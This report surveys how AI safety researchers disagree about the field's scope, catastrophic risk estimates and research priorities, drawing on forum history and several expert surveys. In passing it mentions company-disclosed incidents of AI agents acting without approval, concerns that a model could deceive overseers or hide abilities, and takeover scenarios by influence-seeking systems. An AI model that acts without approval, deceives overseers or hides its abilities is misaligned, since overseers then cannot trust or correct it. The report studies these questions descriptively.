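# Disagreement among AI safety researchers, and how online forums shape it

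## What AI safety researchers argue about, and where

AI safety is research on preventing artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Some researchers test commercial chatbots for dangerous abilities, while others study the philosophical question of whether a very capable machine would have reason to seek power. They work in AI companies, universities, government institutes and small non-profit organisations. They have argued for about two decades about how dangerous AI is and how to make it safer. They have had an unusually large share of these arguments in public, on a few websites where readers vote on what they read.

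*Alignment* is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. In *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, Kaste asked how companies would keep something smarter than people on our side if they built it. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A *risk scenario* is a description of how AI leads to catastrophe. A *research agenda* is a line of safety work based on one view of the problem. For example, a team that expects AI systems to deceive their overseers may study how to read a system's internal computations.

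A person's *p(doom)* is the probability they assign to AI causing an existential catastrophe. People differ in the exact event and date they mean, so their figures are often not comparable. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10 per cent, according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called this "not unreasonable". Elon Musk put the chance of AI "going bad" at 10 to 20 per cent, according to The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*, but the estimate has no date, and "going bad" could mean something much less severe than extinction.

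### The boundary of the field

Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish three conceptions. On the Safety Conception, a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This includes work on biased algorithms, misinformation and privacy as well as extinction, but excludes research on how AI might help people flourish or on who may legitimately wield power through it. On the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic risks from future systems. The Engineering Conception treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which identifies hazards in engineered systems, estimates their likelihood and recommends ways to reduce the total risk. On this view, work counts as AI safety to the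 extent that it uses those methods.

Many researchers would probably agree with the Safety Conception if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini complain that in practice researchers often follow the other two. The AI Alignment Forum's creators, for instance, said their main reason for building it was that misaligned powerful AIs "may pose the greatest risk to our civilization that has ever arisen".

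Their first argument against the narrower boundaries is that most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models and bears on present harms as much as future ones. A language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, the text it learned from, so limiting the field to catastrophic risks would split a single problem. Limiting it to engineering would exclude theoretical work on whether intelligent agents would tend to seek power, which has been central to the field since its beginnings. Their second argument is practical. Two teams could run similar experiments on a present-day model, and only the team that already accepts the catastrophic view would present its result as a contribution to the safety of future systems. Under the Catastrophic Conception, only that team would be doing AI safety.

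In response to the worry that a broader field would neglect extinction, Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that work on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority and could still be prioritized on its merits, although they suspect that it would not be. They compare a research community that ranks projects purely by how much harm each would prevent with communities that restrict their scope in advance. The setup more or less guarantees that the unrestricted community does better. Someone who thinks that extinction outweighs every other harm could accept the whole comparison and still end up with a field that works on little else. The dispute over the field's boundary is therefore partly about which danger matters most. It also affects who gets funding, whom governments consult and who is included in surveys of "AI safety researchers".

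### A field without an agreed problem

Researchers disagree even when the field is narrowed to catastrophic risk. They often describe AI safety as *pre-paradigmatic*, a word that goes back to the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's account of how sciences mature. It means that researchers have not agreed on the field's central problem or on how to judge a solution. Chin, who wrote a guide for newcomers on the Alignment Forum after finding its posts confusing, reports that no description of the alignment problem is universally accepted, and that organisations base their agendas on very different formulations of it.

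Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how very powerful AI would arrive. Early researchers pictured a "seed AI", a program that rewrites its own source code to become steadily more capable, so they studied the mathematics of agency and decision-making. Others expect "prosaic AI", built by scaling up present methods without any new understanding of intelligence. They run experiments on trained neural networks and look for ways to supervise models that outperform their supervisors. A smaller group expects AI to resemble the brain and studies how humans come to have values. A proposal that makes sense under one assumption can look pointless under another, and Chin found that authors often leave their assumptions unstated. Chin allows that the variety may be an advantage, since different groups then cover different ways for things to go wrong. Some researchers doubt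 that the field will ever settle on a single paradigm.

CeSIA's *AI Safety is Challenging*, a chapter in the French safety centre's textbook, gives a similar account and adds that results are hard to judge. Some researchers think others' agendas are barely useful. Alex Turner, the principal author of a mathematical result on instrumental convergence (the idea that agents with very different goals would pursue the same means, such as resources), has since come to think his theorem is a poor way to approach the problem. Companies make chatbots safer with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, but critics fear that it creates an illusion of alignment and makes a deceptive model harder to spot. Some researchers therefore see a setback where others see progress, and there is no accepted test to settle the disagreement. Both texts are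 old by the standards of AI. The newest advance Chin discusses is GPT-3, and CeSIA's references stop at 2024.

### Three disputes that resemble one

People who disagree about "AI risk" may be arguing over whether the danger is real, which danger matters most, or what to do. These disputes are easy to confuse because the same people take part in all of them.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, disputes that the danger is real. According to Africanews' *Egyptians speak on the future of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he has spent years dismissing their warnings as overblown. CeSIA reports that the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Richard Sutton think losing control to AI systems might not be so dire, since it would differ little from raising a child who eventually influences the economy. They disagree with others about what counts as a catastrophe,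 so better forecasts would not resolve the dispute. The disagreement is narrower within the safety field, where Chin finds that almost everyone accepts that AI could become much more powerful, that this could go badly, and that work done today can improve the outcome. A person could accept all three claims with a p(doom) of either 1 or 90 per cent.

Safety researchers disagree much more about which danger deserves attention. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist and one of the field's founders, thinks an AI takeover is more likely, whereas Andrew Critch has described a gradual loss of control. Others worry most about people using AI to build biological weapons. CeSIA judges that no single risk scenario accounts for most of the probability.

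Neither of those answers determines what a person recommends. Musk thinks AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons, but he founded an AI company. Dario Amodei left OpenAI because he thought it took the dangers too lightly, then co-founded Anthropic, which builds the same kind of systems. In September 2026 he called for a global slowdown. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who share much of Amodei's concern about catastrophe, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025.

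### Safety researchers in the public dispute

These arguments reached a much larger audience in September 2026. On the 8th, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives. Both companies had recently disclosed incidents in which their AI agents acted without approval. Later that month, the American public broadcaster NPR published McQue's (2026) *The AI safety debate is confusing*, which divides the participants into factions.

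| Faction | Position | Prominent figures |
|---|---|---|
| Effective accelerationists and the "tech right" | AI will bring great benefits, and regulation would slow it or let China overtake the United States | Marc Andreessen, David Sacks |
| Populist right | AI threatens jobs, children and traditional values, and gives technology companies too much power | Steve Bannon, Tucker Carlson |
| Safetyists | Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or extinction, and governments should regulate it | Geoffrey Hinton, Daniel Kokotajlo |
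| Effective altruists | Humanity's long-term welfare calls for money and effort to reduce existential risks, including those from AI | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Holden Karnofsky |
| AI ethics | Bias, surveillance and the exploitation of workers are happening now, and talk of extinction distracts from them | Timnit Gebru |
| AI as a normal technology | AI is powerful but comparable to earlier technologies, and both utopian and apocalyptic forecasts mislead | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor |

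Narayanan and Kapoor stated the last of these positions in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. They reject the habit of treating AI as something like a separate species.

This report mostly concerns people NPR would class as safetyists or effective altruists, though the line between the two groups is blurry.

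NPR distinguishes effective altruists, who fund the work, from safetyists, who do it and call for regulation, but it lists Yudkowsky, who co-founded a research institute, among the effective altruists. Africanews groups him with Hinton and Amodei as "doomers", a label that opponents often use in derision. Gebru's work on the harms of language models counts as AI safety under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's preferred definition, but not under the definition limited to catastrophic risks, so whether her faction belongs to the field depends on which definition is used.

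Here too, allies who agree that AI is dangerous disagree on policy. Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders appeared at the same Washington conference that month to demand restrictions. Sanders wanted an immediate pause and a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted to slow development and cut China off from American AI technology.

### How the field grew up online

The study of catastrophic risk from AI began largely outside universities. Yudkowsky and others argued about it on mailing lists around 2000 and, from 2006, on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog to which he and Hanson contributed. Yudkowsky also co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which produced most of the early research. When deep learning began to advance faster than expected in the 2010s, OpenAI and DeepMind set up alignment teams, and much of the experimental work started in those teams.

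For some time, outsiders could hardly follow these debates. Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, estimates that in 2017 a person working from public material needed more than 200 hours to be able to contribute, if it was possible at all, because the field depended on conversations with a few researchers around MIRI and Paul Christiano. By 2020, it estimates, there was a viable route that took 20 to 30 hours of reading. These figures are rough and come from an appeal for donations. In 2020, Rohin Shah of DeepMind credited the Alignment Forum with raising the quality of the field's teaching materials from 0.1 to 3 out of 10.

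Forums also let researchers publish and get replies faster. Lightcone quotes a donor who had tried writing about the same subjects in academic philosophy and found that a paper took ten times as long to write as a forum post, then years to publish, and more years to draw replies from strangers.

**LessWrong** is a public forum and group blog about reasoning and, increasingly, about AI. Yudkowsky launched it in 2009. According to the EA Forum's entry on the site, it declined after about 2013, when he turned to fan fiction and another leading contributor, Scott Alexander, started his own blog; a full-time team relaunched it in late 2017 and became Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021. Lightcone counted 4.2 million users and 22 million page views in 2025, but few of those users are active. A year earlier, when the site had some 3 million visitors, Lightcone put the number of active users between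 3,000 and 30,000. Lightcone also claims that LessWrong's ideas have heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies, though it has an obvious interest in saying so. Eli Rose, a grantmaker who had worked on earlier grants to Lightcone, calls LessWrong and the Alignment Forum the main place on the public internet for detailed discussion of safety research agendas.

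**The AI Alignment Forum** is the smaller and more technical site. It opened in October 2018 and replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which had served one school of research. A core goal was to make it easier for new people to start technical alignment research, according to *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018). The same team builds both sites, and they share most features, but membership of the Alignment Forum is restricted. Its readers are mostly alignment researchers and aspiring researchers. In its first three years, several hundred researchers contributed about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments, according to *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* (2021).

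**The Effective Altruism Forum**, or EA Forum, serves a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it. Its subjects include AI, global poverty and pandemics. The forum opened in 2014 with material from an earlier group blog (EA Forum, *Effective Altruism Forum*), and the Centre for Effective Altruism supports it. The centre has been spending less on it. Sarah (2026), who had handed the site to Toby Tremlett, reports in *Moving on from the EA Forum* that staffing fell from the equivalent of about five full-time people to about two during 2025 and roughly one and a half in 2026. She also found that "drama" drew the most engagement and produced the worst comment sections.

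Safety researchers hold many views that never appear on any of these sites. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on in-person interviews with 17 experts, which were conducted because many of the field's opinions exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at AI companies and shared offices.

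## How far researchers disagree about the risks

Surveys on AI catastrophe, which reach some researchers who never post their views online, have covered two different groups. Safety researchers are a small group, and many of them chose the work because they already thought the danger was serious. Machine-learning researchers, who build and study all kinds of AI systems, are far more numerous, and most do not work on safety. News reports tend to call both groups "AI experts". Opinions within each group vary so much that the typical answer is a poor guide to what any one member thinks.

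### Which catastrophe safety researchers expect

In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent an online survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance. They wanted people who had taken time to form their own views on existential risk from AI, and looked for them at MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the funder Open Philanthropy and similar organisations, and among independent researchers. Seventy-five people (56 per cent) replied.

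The survey's main questions concerned the form of a catastrophe rather than its likelihood. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then say how probable it was that each of five scenarios had been the cause. A person who thinks the danger tiny could therefore give the same answers as someone who thinks it nearly certain. The scenarios were these:

- **Superintelligence.** A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. Clarke and colleagues took the name from Nick Bostrom's book.
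- **Influence-seeking systems.** Training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence. Once they are capable enough they fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
- **Easy-to-measure goals.** AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, and humanity permanently loses part of its influence.
- **War.** Developments in AI make possible a war in which people destroy humanity's prospects with nuclear, AI-enabled or other weapons.
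- **Misuse.** One or more people or groups deliberately use AI to bring about the catastrophe, outside such a war.

A sixth option covered everything else.

The median answer was between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each of the five scenarios and 20 per cent for "other". The medians for the five scenarios were similar, but few respondents rated the scenarios about equally likely. Almost all respondents (96 per cent) gave 10 per cent or less to at least one scenario, and 64 per cent did so for at least three. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 per cent or more. The middle half of the answers on superintelligence ran from 5 to 20 per cent, and for some options that range was twice as wide.

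Clarke and colleagues also compared the spread with complete polarisation, in which respondents would split evenly into six camps, each certain of a different option. The mean for every option would then be 16.7 per cent. One sixth of respondents would be 83.3 points from that mean and the rest 16.7 points, giving an average distance of about 28 points. The actual average was between 9 and 18 points, depending on the scenario, or roughly a third to two thirds of the figure for complete polarisation.

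Yet respondents had little confidence in their answers. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die). Many also put their probability on "other" scenarios, most of which nobody had described in public. The median respondent gave only 50 per cent in total to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI systems take control, though these dominated the field's writing at the time. 69 per cent of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario since they entered the field, although they may simply have come to think that something else would happen first.

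The surveyors defined a catastrophe "due to AI" as any existential catastrophe that different decisions about AI could have avoided. This included a nuclear war that a well-aligned AI would have prevented if someone had built it in time. A reader on LessWrong objected that the definition lumps the danger of too much AI together with the danger of too little. The surveyors replied that they had intended to include such cases but should have told the respondents.

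### How likely they think it is

In the same survey, the median estimate of the total risk of an existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time, was 10 per cent. The mean was 23 per cent, because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. For the next fifty years alone, the median was 5 per cent and the mean 12 per cent.

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, asked about total risk in a different way and got much higher numbers. He sent two questions to about 117 people who researched long-term AI topics or had done a lot of such work, at MIRI, FHI, OpenAI, DeepMind and two other organisations, plus some who had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four replied, or 38 per cent. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems do not do what the people deploying them want. The median answer was 30 per cent and the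 mean about 40. He also asked how likely the same outcome was as a result of too little technical safety research. The median answer was 20 per cent and the mean about 30.

These results are hard to reconcile. Clarke and colleagues defined catastrophe to include war and misuse as well as misaligned AI, so it must be at least as likely as the narrower event Bensinger asked about, but their median estimate was a third of Bensinger's.

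The gap is partly explained by who replied. Of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked, five were at MIRI, and their mean answer on misaligned AI was 80 per cent. In the earlier survey, only one of the 43 who gave an affiliation worked there. But respondents from the other organisations in Bensinger's survey still had a median of 26 per cent, so the MIRI staff cannot account for the whole gap. The answer format may have mattered too. Clarke and colleagues offered a list of probabilities that began at 0.0001 per cent and had fourteen options below 10 per cent but only two above 90, while Bensinger left a blank for respondents to fill in. He suggested that a list like theirs makes low answers look normal, and he conceded that knowing he thought the risk was high might have influenced his own respondents.

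Bensinger also did not define "drastic", so respondents had to decide how much loss qualified. One pointed out that a wonderful future might still fall drastically short of a better one, and gave an answer between the one for that reading and the one for outright disaster. Another answered 50 per cent but said the figure would be about 15 per cent on a narrower reading. When readers pressed Bensinger, he said that losing a tenth of the galaxies humanity could reach would count as an existential catastrophe. The readers pointed out that the philosopher Toby Ord reserves the term for cases where very little of humanity's potential remains.

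People inside the field can also misjudge their colleagues. Bensinger predicted in 2017 that at least 80 per cent of safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability above 10 per cent to a catastrophe from unsolved technical problems. In 2021, 11 of the 19 survey respondents from that group (58 per cent) did so.

Both surveys predate ChatGPT, and FHI closed in 2024. The nearest recent equivalent comes from the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, and 59 agreed to let them publish their answers. The median was 25 per cent and the mean 34 per cent. The answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, with the middle half between 14 and 50 per cent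 and nine people at 70 per cent or above. The question did not mention AI, so extinction caused by a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would also count.

Even among these attendees, it was unclear what counted as the event. One put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not count a world without today's kind of humans as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it. Differences over timing explain little of the spread in risk estimates. Attendees who expected human-level AI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only 0.25, which accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation.

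The attendees also disagreed with the field's old priorities. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more effort on the danger that people use AI to seize power, for example to make an authoritarian state permanent. They leaned slightly towards less effort on takeover by misaligned AI, mainly because those who expected human-level AI after 2032 favoured less.

People disagree about how well this group represents the field. One critic thought the invitations covered perhaps 30 per cent of serious thinking about existential risk, and noted that the organisers' reading list had included widely read memos arguing for the same priority that the survey then found. An organiser answered that attendees' votes had soon decided which memos came first, and that many people had thought about these questions well before the event. Another commenter said the invitations might miss some groups, including campaigners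 for a pause and safety researchers in academic machine learning.

Individual researchers who give their figures in public differ just as much. In September 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research released interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Palisade admits that it found them through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss, while Neel Nanda put it at 10 per cent or more and called that an absurdly high number. Irving gave no time limit. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70 per cent within three years, but only if governments do not regulate and companies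 do not slow down together.

### Machine-learning researchers at large

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It has surveyed machine-learning researchers four times since 2016, selecting them by where they publish rather than by their views on the risks.

In late 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers, about 15 per cent of those they had invited, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Only 1,321 researchers answered this version, since respondents received different questions, and their median answer was 5 per cent. The median for "extremely bad" outcomes was also 5 per cent in 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about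 AI in 2022?*, which mentions that another team got a median of 2 per cent on a similar question. Kauk (2026) later put the 2023 wording to 241 language models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

The same researchers often have both high hopes and serious fears. According to AI Impacts, 68 per cent of respondents thought that machines able to outdo humans at every task would more likely turn out well than badly, yet nearly half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. In the peer-reviewed version of the study, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that 59 per cent of the pessimists gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5 per cent chance.

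AI Impacts collected responses to its next survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at six leading venues, including the conferences NeurIPS and ICML. It received 2,052 replies (10 per cent) and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general extinction question was now 10 per cent, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. The fullest press account is Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

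A small shift in opinion can double the median in little more than a year, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. If few choose anything between 5 and 10 per cent, the median jumps from 5 to 10 as soon as more than half answer 10 or more. In 2023, the share answering 10 or more ranged from 41 to 51 per cent across the three versions of the extinction question, according to the study's figures as quoted by IFLScience. In 2024, it was 51 per cent for the three versions combined.

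The answers behind the 2024 median were also widely divided. About half of the respondents gave less than 10 per cent, while 26 per cent gave 25 per cent or more. The mean of the combined answers was 18.2 per cent. Those who answered below 10 per cent can have contributed at most 4.9 points to it, so the rest must have averaged at least 26 per cent. A single figure of 10 per cent is therefore a poor summary, since about half of the respondents saw a remote possibility and the rest, on average, saw something like a one-in-four chance.

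| Survey | Who replied | Event | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2020 | 75 safety and governance researchers (56%) | Existential catastrophe that other decisions about AI could have avoided | 10% | Mean 23% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 researchers on long-term AI topics (38%) | Future drastically less valuable because AI systems do not do what their deployers want | 30% | Mean about 40%, but 80% among MIRI staff |
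| Summit on Existential Security, 2026 | 59 attendees who agreed to publication | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% | Middle half from 14% to 50% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 machine-learning authors (15%) | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | 5% | 38% to 51% gave at least 10%, depending on the question |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 machine-learning authors (10%) | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | 10% | 51% gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25% |

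### Why the figures move

Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts wrote to in 2024 did not reply, and their views may differ from those of the people who did. When Grace (2024) posted *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* on the EA Forum, a reader objected to the 2023 results on these grounds. The reader argued that researchers who are unconcerned about AI risk may never open such a survey, so respondents would be more worried than the profession as a whole, but granted that the surveyors had taken steps against this.

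Most of the people invited to the 2024 survey did not answer, and their views could change the result considerably. About 760 people gave an answer of 10 per cent or more. If everyone who did not answer would have given a lower figure, only about 4 per cent of the people invited would put it at 10 per cent or more. The true share is very probably well above 4 per cent, but the survey alone is not enough to establish how far above.

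Portfolio reports that the surveyors think researchers at the leading AI companies are also under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which the mailing list was drawn. These researchers know the newest systems best. Having too few of them in the sample may skew the figures in either direction, because they have a financial interest in the technology but some of them are among the most alarmed people in the field.

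Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* was harsher. It objected to the 2023 survey's framing, arguing that asking about extinction promotes the idea. The article also linked concern about extinction to effective altruism.

Grace defended her method in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. She wrote that various misunderstandings had led people to underestimate the survey's robustness, and accepted that her own brief descriptions of the method might be partly to blame. The objection about framing can be partly tested against the 2023 results. One of the four questions that year was how good or bad advanced AI would be for humans overall, with "extremely bad" as one of several possible outcomes. On this more neutral question, 38 per cent of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 10 per cent chance, against 41 to 51 per cent on the questions directly about extinction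 or disempowerment. The framing seems to have made some difference, but it does not account for all of the concern. Even the neutral question named human extinction as an example, though, so the comparison does not fully answer the critics.

Portfolio cites a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. This is compatible with a median estimate of 10 per cent, because someone can think a disaster has a one-in-ten chance and still worry more about problems that happen every week.

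Wording had its largest measured effect on a question about timing. In 2024 the respondents' combined forecast gave an even chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the surveyors asked when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. Occupations are made up of tasks, so it is hard to see how these events could be 56 years apart. The surveyors do not fully know why the answers differ so much. A researcher's stated probability of extinction may be just as sensitive to wording.

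Estimates of risk also depend on the event being estimated. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts from research, government, industry and civil society for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts rate each risk anonymously, see how the others reasoned, and revise their answers. After three rounds in late 2025, the panel judged that 18 of 24 kinds of risk each had a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030.

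That result sounds much more alarming than any survey about extinction, but it used a much lower threshold for catastrophe. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains that a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, losses above 100 billion US dollars, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The costliest hurricanes have passed the financial threshold. A forecasting tournament put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at about 3 per cent, which does not contradict the other result.

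The experts on the panel still had widely different priorities after seeing one another's reasoning. Each chose three top concerns from 24 risks. Weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, appeared on 26.8 per cent of the lists, and concentration of power appeared on 23.5 per cent. If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have appeared on about 12.5 per cent.

### Present harms and future catastrophe

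The Delphi panel had to rank discrimination and loss of privacy alongside weapons and dangerous capabilities. Many researchers see a choice between work on the present harms that the AI ethics camp stresses and work on a catastrophe that may never happen.

The case for putting present harms first rests partly on evidence. These harms have identifiable victims, and regulators can measure them and try another remedy if one fails. Estimates of extinction risk have no track record, and even the AI Impacts surveyors warn that expert judgement may be inaccurate about a danger without precedent. The case for putting catastrophe first rests on scale and finality. Nobody could learn from an extinction afterwards, and a 5 per cent chance of losing everyone can outweigh a certain but limited harm. The two sides therefore disagree about how far to trust a number that nobody can check, and about how to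 weigh a small chance of an enormous loss. Someone could accept the 5 per cent estimate and still put present harms first, for example because they think people who suffer now have a stronger claim to help.

Most machine-learning researchers do not clearly belong to one side. According to Portfolio, 83 per cent of respondents to the 2024 survey thought that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 77 per cent thought the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Around 70 per cent were as concerned about dangerous groups gaining tools such as engineered viruses, about authoritarian control of populations, and about growing inequality. Only 46 per cent were as concerned about powerful AI with badly set goals.

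This last figure does not necessarily contradict the 51 per cent who gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10 per cent chance. The question about concern covered only thirty years, while the general question about extinction had no deadline. A researcher who expects dangerous systems late in the century could answer both consistently.

A smaller poll by the publication Cybernews in October 2026, of 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers, shows the same mixture. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that most of them saw the major risks in how people use AI and in its effects on society. Yet 64 per cent also found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. The percentages are only a rough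 indication, because there were few respondents and it is unclear how Cybernews chose them.

Some dangers concern both programmes. When the Delphi panel assumed that governments and companies had taken cost-effective precautions, it still put five risks above 10 per cent. These included inequality and unemployment and environmental harm, as well as dangerous capabilities and weapons. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) likewise discusses future systems but also treats deepfakes, scams and biased outputs as harms that are already happening. Its contributors said they still disagreed on questions "minor and major" about capabilities, risks and ways to reduce those risks.

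The most heated dispute is over the AI ethics camp's charge that warnings about extinction are a distraction. Critics quoted in Scientific American say the warnings distract researchers and regulators as well as the public. If they are right, safety researchers who publicise the risk of extinction do harm even when their estimates are sound.

In a 2025 paper in the journal PNAS, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three online experiments, with more than 10,000 participants, that tested a version of this claim. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, and then measured participants' concerns about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. Overall, participants were much more concerned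 about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence against the idea that the public can hold only one fear about AI at a time. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because parliamentary committees have limited time and funders have limited money. Hoes and Gilardi measured what people felt after reading headlines, so their experiments don't show whether talk of extinction has changed which laws politicians write or which research gets grants.

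## How far researchers disagree about the remedies

Laws and grants also depend on what researchers think would reduce the danger. The evidence comes from small surveys, forum polls and interviews. It shows that researchers disagree about which research is worth doing and whether companies should keep building more powerful systems in the meantime.

### Whether the field is on track

AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in 2024. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, report that respondents generally did not think the field was on track to solve alignment before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Respondents also doubted that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well.

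The sample may not represent the field. AE Studio found nearly all of its respondents through a post on LessWrong, and promised to donate 40 dollars to safety organisations for each eligible reply. The survey therefore mainly reached people who read the site and considered themselves alignment researchers. Most were under 30, and roughly 60 per cent had been in the field for less than two years, although 18 per cent said they led or helped lead an alignment organisation. Nobody who named an employer worked at MIRI or Google DeepMind. Researchers who expect ordinary engineering to be enough have less reason to spend time on LessWrong, so the survey may have missed many of these optimists.

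AE Studio also has a stake in the answer. It works on approaches it considers neglected, and Berg and colleagues conclude that such approaches deserve more support. But someone could agree that the field is behind and conclude instead that the popular approaches need more money, or that everyone needs more time.

The result of a later survey seems more hopeful. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) found that 52 of 53 respondents could identify at least one line of research that was important and likely to progress with modest funding. The two results are compatible, since a field can contain many worthwhile projects and still move too slowly.

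### Which research deserves the money

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to tell funders where more money would do the most good. They divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers, mainly people whose publications they had used as examples of those areas. About one in ten took part, between December 2024 and March 2025, and each rated only areas within their own expertise.

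Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a scale from 1 to 5. The *importance* statement was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses. The *tractability* statement was that about $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. An area's *promise* is its average importance multiplied by its average tractability, so the highest possible score is 25.

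Nine people rated the oversight and monitoring of AI agents, for example. Only one set of importance ratings fits the published average and variance: seven 5s, one 4 and one 3, for an average of 4.67. The tractability ratings must have been three 5s, five 4s and one 3, for an average of 4.22. Multiplying the two averages gives a promise score of 19.70, which ranked the area fourth.

Access control, a branch of computer security, had a higher average for importance (4.75). But its raters doubted that 10 million dollars would achieve much, so they gave it only 2.75 for tractability. Its promise score was therefore 13.06, which ranked it 44th. A government with a billion dollars to spend could agree with all these ratings and still fund access control first.

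The exact order means little. Research on forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow came first, with a score of 21.25, but only three people rated its importance. All three gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 4, it would have come third.

The spread of the ratings suggests that researchers agree much more about how to find out whether a system is dangerous than about how to make it safe. Raters agreed most about evaluation and monitoring. Sixteen people rated work on detecting abilities that a model hides or that nobody has measured, and the variance of their answers, averaged over the two questions, was only 0.29. The most disputed area was designing AI architectures that can be verified as safe, with a variance of 2.80. A group split evenly between 1s and 5s would have a variance of a little over 4.

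The definitions may partly explain why evaluation ranked at the top, since a new test is a measurable result that a team can deliver in two years. The threshold for severe harm is also far below extinction, so a researcher who cares only about extinction could rank the areas quite differently. The ranking covers only 76 areas because the other 29 had too few ratings. Those 29 include every area under fairness, privacy, accountability and ethics, so the survey cannot show how the work favoured by the AI ethics camp compares with the rest.

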